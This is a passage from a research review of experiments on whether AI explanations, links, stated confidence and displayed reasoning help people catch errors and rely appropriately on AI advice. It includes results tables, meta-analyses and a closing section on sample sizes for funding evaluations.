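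Some studies report that explanations help clinicians tell good advice from bad. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes one that deliberately included both right and wrong recommendations. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones. But the review cites the same study as one of three in which reliance on the AI was linked with overreliance or similar biases. Other positive results are harder to interpret because the AI was never wrong, as in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024).

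Studies with real patients have mostly addressed other questions. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (2024) compared an AI with dermatologists in German clinics, but did not study explanations or whether the AI changed doctors' decisions. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) comes closer, because a hospital has begun using its AI, which recommends insulin doses and gives reasons. Without telling the doctors, the researchers also tested false explanations, made by shuffling the reasons and their weights. This is a good way to test whether doctors read explanations critically, but it covered only ten cases. The test's main measure also combined dose accuracy with the doctor's confidence, so a doctor could score better by feeling surer about the same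 dose.

Clinicians often want explanations to help them decide how to act, rather than to help them trust the AI. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), clinicians who treat HIV discussed an AI that flags high-risk patients. They said they would come to trust it by comparing its predictions with their own judgement over time. They wanted to know why it had flagged a patient so that they could decide what to do next.

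## Written explanations and sources from language models

In most of the experiments so far, the explanation came from a separate technique such as LIME, from a system built to explain itself, or from a researcher. A language model writes its own explanations. If someone asks whether the lungs or the skin contain more water, the model usually answers and then adds a fluent paragraph of reasons. The answer or the facts in the paragraph may be wrong, and the model may not have used those facts to reach its answer.

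### Whether the reasons are the real ones

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it makes sense to people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* adds a third quality, utility, or whether the explanation helps people do what they are trying to do. Fluent text is nearly always plausible, so plausibility is weak evidence of faithfulness or utility.

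One way to test an explanation's faithfulness is to change the input and check whether the explanation reflects the change. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of a model interpreting a sentence about Jordan, who stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. The model chooses one answer and explains that staying late is generous. Suppose inserting the word "secretly" makes the model switch to the other answer. Only that word has changed, so a faithful explanation must mention it. If the model still writes about generosity, its stated reason is not what changed its answer.

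*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answers to related questions. The explanations helped across 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They helped more than explanations that other models, even stronger ones, wrote for the same answers. Models' explanations therefore seem to contain some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks, though the researchers still see significant room for improvement.

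The gap depends heavily on model size. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit an input so that their own answer would change. In the loan example, a model that recommends refusal might lower the applicant's debt to $12,000. If it still recommends refusal when given the edited application, its explanation was wrong about its own behaviour. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. That can't continue for many doublings, but a bank using a small model should put less faith in the model's reasons than a bank using a large one.

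There are also general reasons to doubt a language model's explanations of its own answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to a record of how it produced the answer. Asking for an explanation can change the answer.

Unfaithful reasons matter most when a user draws conclusions about the next case. A loan officer who reads that the model recommended refusal because of two missed payments may think this is fair and trust the model with other applicants. If the applicant's postcode was the deciding factor, the officer is trusting a rule the model does not follow. Faithfulness matters less for a single answer that the user can check, as Fok and Weld argued.

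Many users assume that a model's stated reasons show how it produced its answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT to answer questions. Nine treated its responses as at least a partial account of how it had reached its answers, often because it cited a source or laid out its steps. Three others, who knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected the idea.

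### Explanations, links and contradictions

Kim and colleagues then ran an experiment with 308 adults in the United States. Each participant answered eight two-choice questions about obscure facts, and before answering each one saw a response from an invented assistant called Theta. Theta was right half the time. The researchers randomly varied whether its response included an explanation written by ChatGPT and whether it included three links found by the AI search engine Perplexity. They checked that the links were real and relevant.

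| | Answer only | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta when it was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with Theta when it was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Confidence in own answer when Theta was right (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
| Confidence in own answer when Theta was wrong (1 to 7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
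| Wanted to ask a follow-up question when Theta was wrong | 65.3% | 27.6% | 47.1% | 25.6% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, an effect that few of the explanations in earlier experiments had. Both made people more confident even when Theta was wrong, and less inclined to ask further questions. The confidence ratings alone would not have shown that links helped people find errors and explanations did not.

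Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test could answer, so the wrong answer often sounded more likely than the right one. The differences between columns are therefore more informative than the absolute levels.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, participants got the right answer 37.0% of the time if they clicked a link, 24.2% if they had links but didn't click, and 19.5% if they had no links. Clicking probably helped, but the people who clicked may also have been more careful to begin with.

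Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. Asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. Kim and colleagues had not planted the contradictions, so the difference may have arisen because those three questions were easier to doubt.

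The best format depends on how accurate the AI is. When Theta was right half the time, people answered about 53% of questions correctly with links alone and 48% with explanations alone. If they behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 90% of the time, they would get 69% with links alone, 72% with explanations alone and 74% with both. Explanations alone would start to produce better results than links alone once the assistant was right about 75% of the time. Current models answer most factual questions correctly, so a company that judged its product by users' average accuracy could reasonably show explanations, even though its users would then accept more of the remaining errors.

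### An explanation or the original passages

In an earlier experiment, people could read the evidence without leaving the page. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each as true or false. The claims came from a collection that online workers had written to fool readers. One group had no help, and another saw ten passages from Wikipedia. The other three groups saw explanations by GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. It was given the same passages and judged 78% of the claims correctly.

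| What people saw | Accuracy when the model's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| The model's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| The model's arguments for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people judged claims about as accurately with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), and explanations cut the time per claim from two and a half minutes to one. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than chance.

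Adding the passages to the explanation did not clearly solve the problem. People who had both took as long as those with passages alone and got only 43% of these claims right. With 16 people in each group, the gap between 43% and 54% could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the benefits of the two added together.

Showing people arguments for and against a claim significantly reduced overreliance on the model but also caused new errors. If the model judged 78 of 100 claims correctly, replacing its ordinary explanations with arguments on both sides would prevent about five human errors and cause about eleven. These new errors arise because the model could argue convincingly for a false claim. Given the false claim that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers for career wins, the model correctly placed him fifth in one argument and simply repeated that he was third in the other.

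Si and colleagues also asked people how they had decided. Among those who saw only the explanation and correctly rejected it, the most common reason (40.7%) was that it contradicted itself. One claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. The model called it false, then wrote that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Readers can notice this without knowing anything about Hughes. Such contradictions are probably less common in explanations from current models, which would be good for accuracy but would remove one of the few clues for readers without specialist knowledge.

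### Longer answers and hedged answers

A language model assigns a probability to its answer, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much of that information the text conveys to users. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right.

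The researchers scored these estimates by taking every pair of one right and one wrong answer and counting how often the right one had received the higher estimate. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so they contained useful information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey.

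In a second experiment, 179 people saw answers with long explanations, short explanations or no reasons. Each answer began with a phrase such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure". Long explanations made people more confident than short ones, and short ones made them more confident than none. But long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People scored 0.54 on this with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, which is evidence against any real difference.

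People were much more confident in an answer when its opening phrase sounded certain than when it sounded unsure. The tone in this experiment did not depend on the probability the model actually assigned to its answer, so Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed only the responses in which the two happened to match. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is encouraging, but it is a simulation from selected responses. Nobody in the experiment used a system that consistently hedged when unsure, and people might learn to ignore one that hedged often.

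Better estimates didn't lead to better answers either. In the multiple-choice part of the work, participants also chose answers themselves, and honest hedging didn't make those answers more accurate. On questions where they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. As in the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people knew too little to improve on answers they had good reason to doubt.

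A model's stated confidence can also mislead users. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,364 people. Participants became more confident in their own answers after seeing a model's answer, especially if they also saw how confident the model was. If the model is overconfident, its users are likely to become overconfident too.

### A verdict, its explanation and the evidence

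In *Show me the evidence*, a fact-checking experiment published in January 2026, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues gave 208 people eight claims each. One was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The AI's verdict on that claim was "false", with 31% certainty. Participants could also use the AI's explanation and click two boxes to read the documents behind the verdict and explanation. They then decided whether to use the verdict or "do more research". The verdict was wrong for half of the claims.

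The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. One group saw reasons for the verdict, for example that the windmill claim rests on a misleading quotation. Another saw reasons for the AI's level of certainty, such as passages that agreed or conflicted with the claim. The third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage.

| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the certainty |
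|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened both documents for every claim | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Decisions in which people said they used the evidence | 67.8% | 71.0% | 64.8% |

Neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often people used correct or incorrect verdicts, and neither changed how much trust they reported. Explanations made people less likely to open all the documents.

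People used the evidence far more than in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Only three of the 208 participants never opened a document, perhaps because the text appeared in the same window and took one click to read. Participants also used far fewer wrong answers, but this comparison is rough because the questions were different and "do more research" was an easy way to avoid a mistake. Everyone had access to the documents, so this experiment can't show how much the documents helped.

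The link mentioned earlier between trust and what people used was weak. People with higher trust tended to use the AI's explanations in more decisions (r = 0.26) and the evidence in fewer (r = −0.29), but each correlation accounts for less than a tenth of the variation. People who trust the AI may see no need for the evidence. Alternatively, because the AI was often wrong, people who read the evidence may have noticed its errors and trusted it less. In that case, lower trust would be a sign that the evidence was helping people judge the AI.

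Across all participants, trust correlated positively with use of the AI's verdicts (r = 0.425), but the paper reports negative correlations within each of the three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). These figures could all be correct only if the groups differed greatly in average trust and reliance, and they did not. One set probably has the wrong sign, so the other trust correlations also need some caution until Warren and colleagues explain the discrepancy. The thesis cited earlier for these trust results, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints the paper as a chapter, so it does not count as a second experiment.

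The researchers had removed the names of the documents' sources so that participants would not favour familiar outlets. Participants complained about this and tried to judge each document's reliability by its style. Some took statistics as a sign of a respectable source, which anyone who wanted to mislead them could exploit.

### Showing people the model's reasoning

Many recent models write a long chain of steps before they answer. Some companies publish this text, while others, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, show users what seems to be a summary. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether either version helps people who can't solve the problem themselves. They gave high-school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each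 problem came with a model's answer, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
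| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning text accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning text makes people accept answers whether or not they are right. That conclusion better fits the argument written to defend the answer. People found this argument the most helpful of the explanations, and they accepted the most wrong answers when they read it.

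People who saw arguments for and against an answer did better than the other groups when the answer was wrong, as in the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues. But each group had only 25 people, so each percentage is based on about 100 judgements. The advantage over people who saw only the answer was about seven judgements, and the main text reports no significance tests.

A confusing explanation may be a useful warning that an answer is wrong, and a tidy summary could hide it. When people found the full reasoning text helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they did not, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Most of the answers with unhelpful text were wrong, so the text may have been harder to follow on questions that were difficult for the model.

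The layout of the steps may also matter. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people at a university GPT-5's solutions to problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge. Each solution appeared in six layouts, and they planted one error in some versions.

| Layout | Preferred overall | Found the planted error | Saw an error where there was none | Would rely on it (1 to 5) |
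|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4.04 |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% | 3.88 |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% | 3.52 |

The other three layouts were less popular, and people found 52% to 73% of the errors in them. The layout people preferred overall was one of the worst for finding errors. Their answers about reliance were a better guide, since they were most willing to rely on the plain steps. Each layout received only 50 judgements, split between versions with and without an error, so the difference in false alarms between the plain steps and the plan amounts to about three people. The difference in finding errors is larger and less likely to be due to chance.

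Participants in this experiment could follow the problems, which used arithmetic that schoolchildren learn. In the exam experiment, though, displayed reasoning seemed to help more when people were less able to check the steps. When participants said they did not know how to solve a problem, they judged 58.9% of answers correctly with the full reasoning text and 46.7% with the answer alone. When they said they knew the answer at once, they judged 63.6% correctly with the text and 80.0% without it. These comparisons are only a hint, because they divide already small groups by how much people said they knew.

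### What raises confidence and what exposes errors

Among these researchers, only Warren and colleagues reported results from a full trust questionnaire, and they found no effect of explanations on the scores. Most of the others measured how confident people were in an answer, which is close to trust in a single response but does not show whether people would trust the system next time.

| Feature of the response | Effect on confidence | Effect on finding errors | Main evidence |
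|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the answer | Raise it, and longer ones raise it more | None, or harmful when the answer is wrong | Kim and colleagues; Steyvers and colleagues; Si and colleagues |
| Links to accurate sources | Raise it | Help somewhat | Kim and colleagues |
| Uncertainty that matches the model's own probability | Lowers it for doubtful answers | Helps people see which answers are doubtful, but not what the right answer is | Steyvers and colleagues |
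| Visible contradictions | Lower people's opinion of the explanation | Help those who notice them | Kim and colleagues; Si and colleagues |

The case for links is the most useful to designers, because they can add links to every answer, while contradictions appear only by accident. It is also the easiest to overstate, because it depends on one experiment with links that the researchers had vetted. Real assistants sometimes cite pages that do not support their answers. Biswas and Lin mention an experiment in which citations raised trust even when the support was weak. If users seldom click, a link that does not support the answer may reassure them as much as one that does.

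### Sources in real conversations

Biswas and Lin found few links in logs of real chatbot conversations. Among the answers that users could have questioned, 31.9% referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. For example, an answer might attribute a deadline to an agency's official notice without linking to it. The software that detected these references made mistakes, but even after a correction for false positives, references to authorities outnumbered web addresses by about 16 to 1.

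Users may have seen more links than these figures suggest, because the logs may have lost some. Perplexity normally shows its sources, but in the logs about 40% of its answers that seemed to cite something had no source attached. The conversations date from 2023 to 2025, and assistants that search the web have since become more common.

Users were slightly more likely to ask for support for an answer or dispute it when it expressed uncertainty, and they were also more likely to do so when it contained a web address. Links may not be the cause, since assistants may provide them mainly on contested subjects or after a user has already raised doubts. Displayed reasoning had no consistent relationship with what users did next. It was associated more with disputing the answer in one of the two collections and more with asking for support in the other.

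A small share of conversations accounted for much of the questioning. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five answers that users could have questioned, users questioned more than 70% of those answers. Such conversations were nearly three times as common when people wanted technical help as when they wanted help with writing. One likely reason is that users can tell without an explanation that an answer is wrong when a program fails to run, but a badly argued paragraph gives no such clear sign.

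## What the cases and the pooled studies have in common

Many of the experiments described so far were too small to detect modest effects, and each tested particular designs on particular tasks. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. This makes small effects easier to detect, but opposite effects can cancel out.

### Explainability and stated trust

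Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.194 between the explainability of AI systems and users' trust in them. Squaring that gives 0.038, so explainability accounts for less than 4% of the variation in trust. The rest comes from other factors, such as how well the system works and how people feel about technology in general.

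This correlation is "moderate" in the paper's abstract but "weak" in its results section, which is the right label on the scale used there, where moderate correlations start at 0.3. Still, the share of variation can make an effect sound smaller than it is. If the correlation came entirely from experiments with two equal groups, people with explanations would score about 0.4 standard deviations higher on trust than people without them. On a seven-point scale, that might mean an average of 4.9 instead of 4.5.

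The correlation probably overstates the effect of adding an explanation. Atf and Lewis do not separate experiments that gave explanations to only some people from surveys in which the same people rated both explainability and trust. In the surveys, the two ratings can rise together just because some people rate everything generously, which may also have happened in Silva and colleagues' experiment.

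Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation, so the result mostly reflects the trust people report. About 78% of the variation in the studies' results was more than chance would produce. The paper's estimate of that variation implies that the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.38 depending on the setting, so a company that adds explanations to its product can't assume it will get the average.

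### Explanations and accuracy

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 experiments from 27 articles. Each experiment measured how often people made the correct choice and gave different kinds of help to separate groups. Haag first compared people given AI advice with explanations to people given no help, using data from 4,589 participants. Haag then compared AI advice with and without explanations, using data from 7,706 participants.

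Two earlier analyses made the same comparisons with fewer articles: *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) and *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024). The table gives the gains in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals for the second comparison.

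| Analysis | Articles | Gain over no help | Gain over advice without explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 9 | 0.59 | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag, 2024 | 14 | 0.48 | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18) |
| Haag, 2026 | 27 | 0.52 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

In many of these experiments, participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of around 10 percentage points. With that spread, AI advice with an explanation would raise accuracy by about 5 points over no help, but by only about 1 point over the same advice without one, so most of the benefit comes from the AI's answer.

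The estimated effect of explanations hardly changed as the evidence grew. It became statistically significant in 2026 because the margin of error shrank. However, the three analyses share some experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent analyses would be.

Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag graded each experiment's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment, participants excluded after the fact and selective reporting. Explanations improved performance by 0.05 standard deviations in low-risk experiments, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones, and these differences were significant (p = 0.02). Only four experiments were high-risk, so the 0.28 is rough. Without them, the overall gain falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant (p = 0.06). In the comparison with people who had no help,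 gains were larger in the low-risk experiments, so the benefit of AI advice looks much more secure.

The kind of explanation made no significant difference (p = 0.49). Feature attributions improved performance by 0.11 standard deviations and example-based explanations by 0.07, while counterfactuals reduced it by 0.02. In Haag's 2024 analysis, feature attributions came last at 0.06, behind counterfactuals (0.17) and examples (0.18). Because the order changed this much when more articles were included, designers shouldn't use it to choose an explanation.

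These categories are broad, though. Feature attributions, for example, include heat maps, highlighted words and bar charts. A good version of one could still beat a poor version of another. Haag suggests that the fit between the explanation and the task matters more than the kind of explanation. That is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not measure fit.

The small average could also hide larger effects on how people respond to right and wrong advice. A meta-analysis of accuracy would record no effect in the earlier loan example, even though the explanation made the officer worse at catching the AI's errors.

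### Who is better at the task

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a broader meta-analysis, found that the relative skill of people and AI matters much more than explanations. It covered 106 experiments that reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. Neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected how well they did together. This is a less direct test than Haag's because it compares experiments that may differ in many other ways, but the result is consistent with Haag's. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations and confidence scores.

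On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same research project, which had the same design and equally accurate AIs.

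| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to overrule the AI. If so, an explanation may do little to help someone who couldn't judge the answer without it. The result also helps explain a finding by Bansal and colleagues, who chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good. The two together did better than either alone, with or without explanations.

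### Three ways to define appropriate reliance

Overall accuracy can't show whether people follow the right advice. For their 2026 review, Raees and Papangelis therefore chose 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, overreliance or underreliance through behaviour. These studies take three views of what appropriate reliance means:

- The traditional view, in 10 studies, looks at the final decision. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, even if the user had already made the same mistake alone.
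- The appropriateness view, also in 10 studies, uses the correct-switch and hold-out ratios. It counts only cases in which the user and the AI first disagree.
- The dominance view, in two studies, asks whether the AI's influence improved the decision or made it worse.

The choice changes the measured overreliance even when the person's behavior is the same. In the earlier loan example, the officer who saw advice without an explanation accepted 13 of the AI's 20 wrong recommendations, so her overreliance is 65% under the traditional view. The appropriateness view leaves out the six cases where she had already made the mistake herself. She accepted the AI's advice in 7 of the remaining 14, or 50%. A formula in the review's appendix divides those seven cases by all 38 disagreements, which gives 18%.

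If a user gives up a wrong answer for the AI's right one, this counts as correct reliance on AI under the appropriateness view but as "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view. Headline figures for overreliance from different studies could therefore easily be measuring different things.

Raees and Papangelis report that interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, harmed it in five and had no explicit effect in six. These counts cover much more than explanations:

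| Effect on appropriate reliance | Examples |
|---|---|
| Positive | Forcing designs, second opinions, explanations that set out a logical deduction |
| Negative | Difficult tasks, a poor first impression of the AI, asking users to assess themselves |
| No explicit effect | Feature attributions, example-based explanations, showing the AI's uncertainty |

The "negative" group includes conditions that no designer would add on purpose, so not all five were attempts to help that backfired. The maze experiments appear in both the positive and negative groups because they tested the effort of checking and the difficulty of the task. A simple count also weights small and large effects equally. Still, the two most common kinds of explanation are in the group with no effect, which fits the small gains in Haag's analysis. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay people or online workers, so the review provides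 little evidence about professionals.

### The cases side by side

The table shows the effects of explanations in the main experiments from earlier sections, compared with unexplained advice where the experiment allowed it. A dash means there is no comparable result.

| Explanation and task | Stated trust or confidence | Reliance | Catching errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations of a simulated car's driving | Slightly higher | – | – |
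| The same car also taking advice | Higher, but the car also drove better | – | – |
| Seven kinds of explanation for common-sense questions | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Highlighted words in hotel reviews | No change | More switches to right answers | No clear change |
| Reasons for the AI's answer on beer reviews | – | Higher | Worse |
| Visible weights for flat prices | Higher in one experiment but not in another | No change for ordinary flats | Worse, unless people priced the flat first or saw a warning |
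| Forcing designs for meals, compared with explanations shown at once | Slightly lower, possibly by chance | Lower | Better |
| Highlighted paths in hard mazes | – | Lower when the AI was wrong | Better |
| Heat maps from an AI biased by age | – | – | No significant improvement |
| Named features of skin lesions | Slightly higher | Slightly higher | No better |
| A language model's reasons for factual answers | Higher | Higher | Worse |
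| Links to sources for the same answers | Higher | Higher when the AI was right, lower when it was wrong | Better |
| Reasons for a fact-checking verdict | No change | No change | No change |

People clearly caught more errors in three of these cases: forcing designs, highlighted paths and links to sources. Forcing designs push people to work on the problem themselves, while paths and links give them something to check. Of the three, only links also raised people's stated confidence.

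Higher trust or confidence is therefore a poor sign that an explanation helps people catch errors. A language model's written reasons and its links both raised confidence, but the written reasons made people worse at catching errors.

These experiments are not a random sample of the field, and some rows in the table depend on a single study. The table is therefore more useful for showing that the three outcomes can diverge than for estimating how often they do.

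### Do explanations help when the AI is wrong?

According to Turek's 2021 slides on the DARPA programme, hosted by the National Academies, explanations are more helpful when the AI is wrong. Several rows of the table seem to contradict this, and other experiments found even larger problems. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes one by Lakkaraju and Bastani, in which the 41 participants were 9.8 times more likely to trust a faulty AI if it came with a misleading explanation, although its decisions were the same.

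People may not notice when explanations make their decisions worse. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) reports an experiment on matching academic papers with suitable reviewers. Most participants who saw highlighted text thought it was helpful, yet they made significantly worse decisions. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), Pafla, Larson and Hancock tested explanations on 136 people answering questions. Participants found highlights made by people more helpful than highlights made by software, but those who trusted the AI and its explanations more tended to do worse. This is a correlation, so the trust may not have caused the mistakes.

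Part of the conflict probably comes from what the researchers measured. The best evidence that can be linked to DARPA's claim is the Rutgers team's finding that heat maps helped lay people detect an AI's errors in everyday photographs. Those people could presumably see what was in each picture, so the heat map only had to help them understand what the AI had done, not find the right answer.

A test of this kind can make explanations look more helpful when the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI labels 80 of 100 photographs correctly, and a participant has to guess the AI's label for each one. Without an explanation, she names what she sees, so she guesses all 80 correct labels and misses all 20 wrong ones. An explanation can't improve her perfect score on the 80, so it can only help on the 20. That benefit would be real, but it would not show that an explanation can help a loan officer reject bad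 advice when she doesn't know whether the applicant will repay.

The user's knowledge matters too. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which deliberately incorrect explanations made people less accurate at identifying birds with an AI's help. Non-experts' accuracy fell the most. In a similar experiment on architectural styles, incorrect explanations also left people worse at the task when they later worked alone, so a bad explanation can teach people something false as well as cause a single wrong decision.

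But knowledge explains only part of the conflict. The clinicians who saw heat maps from the age-biased AI and the people who priced the three-bathroom flat presumably knew enough to spot the problem, but the explanations did not clearly help them.

Experiments can also differ in the explanations they use. Some explanations of wrong answers contain a visible mistake, such as a maze path that goes through a wall, which should help people catch the error. Others are good arguments for the wrong answer, like those Bansal and colleagues used for the law-school questions, and should mislead people.

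*Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) shows how much the accuracy of explanations can matter. Participants used an AI to help them answer questions about activities in videos. They made fewer errors with accurate explanations than with inaccurate ones, and inaccurate explanations were worse than none. The AI's answers were the same in all three groups, so the explanations must have caused the difference.

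Different explanations can have different effects even within one task. Schemmer and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and others on judging the fat content of meals. Examples helped people identify the AI's errors better than rules did, but people preferred the rules and trusted them more. In an experiment by Carton and others on abusive online comments, highlighted words led people to miss more abusive comments but wrongly flag fewer harmless ones, so whether the highlights helped depends on which mistake matters more.

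Judging a single answer is also different from learning how a system tends to behave. In a game like the one in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, a player who learns that the AI is bad at defending can stop asking it to defend, without spotting a bad decision as it happens. Most of the experiments in which people accepted more wrong advice used separate questions, which gave people less opportunity to learn such a pattern.

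DARPA's more favourable result therefore most likely comes from the measure it used, while users' knowledge and the form of the explanation partly account for the differences among the other experiments. Researchers could test this by showing experts and novices the same AI errors and explanations, and randomly assigning half of each group to predict the AI's answer and half to make the decision themselves.

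## How explanation research should be funded and judged

What funders ask for largely determines whether anyone runs such an experiment. A funder can spread its money over many approaches and let each team choose its own test problems, or it can make every team use the same ones. DARPA planned to do both in turn but dropped the common problems.

### Many approaches or one common test

Broad funding suits a field in which nobody knows what will work, because choosing a common test early can decide which approach wins. If DARPA had picked chest X-rays as its common problem in 2017, teams that highlighted parts of images would have had an advantage, and a team explaining how a drone plans its route could not have taken part.

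Judging every project by the same test also limits what researchers look for. Carnegie Mellon's tool for finding backdoors came out of a programme meant mainly for end users. The tool would have earned no points in a competition scored on end users' trust, and the team might have dropped it.

When a programme is as broad as DARPA's, nobody can rank its methods. Teams that choose their own problems will also tend to choose ones that suit their methods, so eleven real successes on eleven such problems would be weak evidence of how well the methods would work on others.

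A funder can avoid most of this by paying for many approaches first and setting common problems later, as DARPA had intended. The later stage is useful only if it includes enough participants to detect differences between the methods.

### How many people a ranking takes

The smaller the difference researchers want to detect, the more people they need. For two equal groups, a standard approximation is:

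n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

n is the number of people in each group, and d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 comes from 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, each group needs 392 people (2 × 7.84 / 0.04). If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that is a difference of 2 points. DARPA's 12,700 participants would have been enough for about 32 such groups.

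Comparing eleven methods with each other involves 55 pairs. With a 5% threshold, two or three pairs would probably look different by chance even if all the methods were equally good. Dividing the threshold by 55 corrects for this. It raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.32 and n, the number of people needed in each group, to about 865. Eleven groups would then need about 9,500 people, and the programme had enough.

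However, this assumes that all eleven methods explain the same AI. Many of DARPA's teams built their explanations into their own systems, and people may do better with one system simply because its answers are better. To account for this, each team would need a second group using its system without explanations, and researchers would compare the gains from adding explanations. The difference between two gains has twice the variance of the difference between two groups, so each group would have to be twice as large, and there would be twice as many groups.

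| Question, for a difference of 0.2 standard deviations | People per group | Groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one explanation beat unexplained advice? | 392 | 2 | 784 |
| Which of eleven explanations of the same AI is best? | 865 | 11 | 9,500 |
| Which of eleven systems gains most from its explanations? | 1,730 | 22 | 38,000 |

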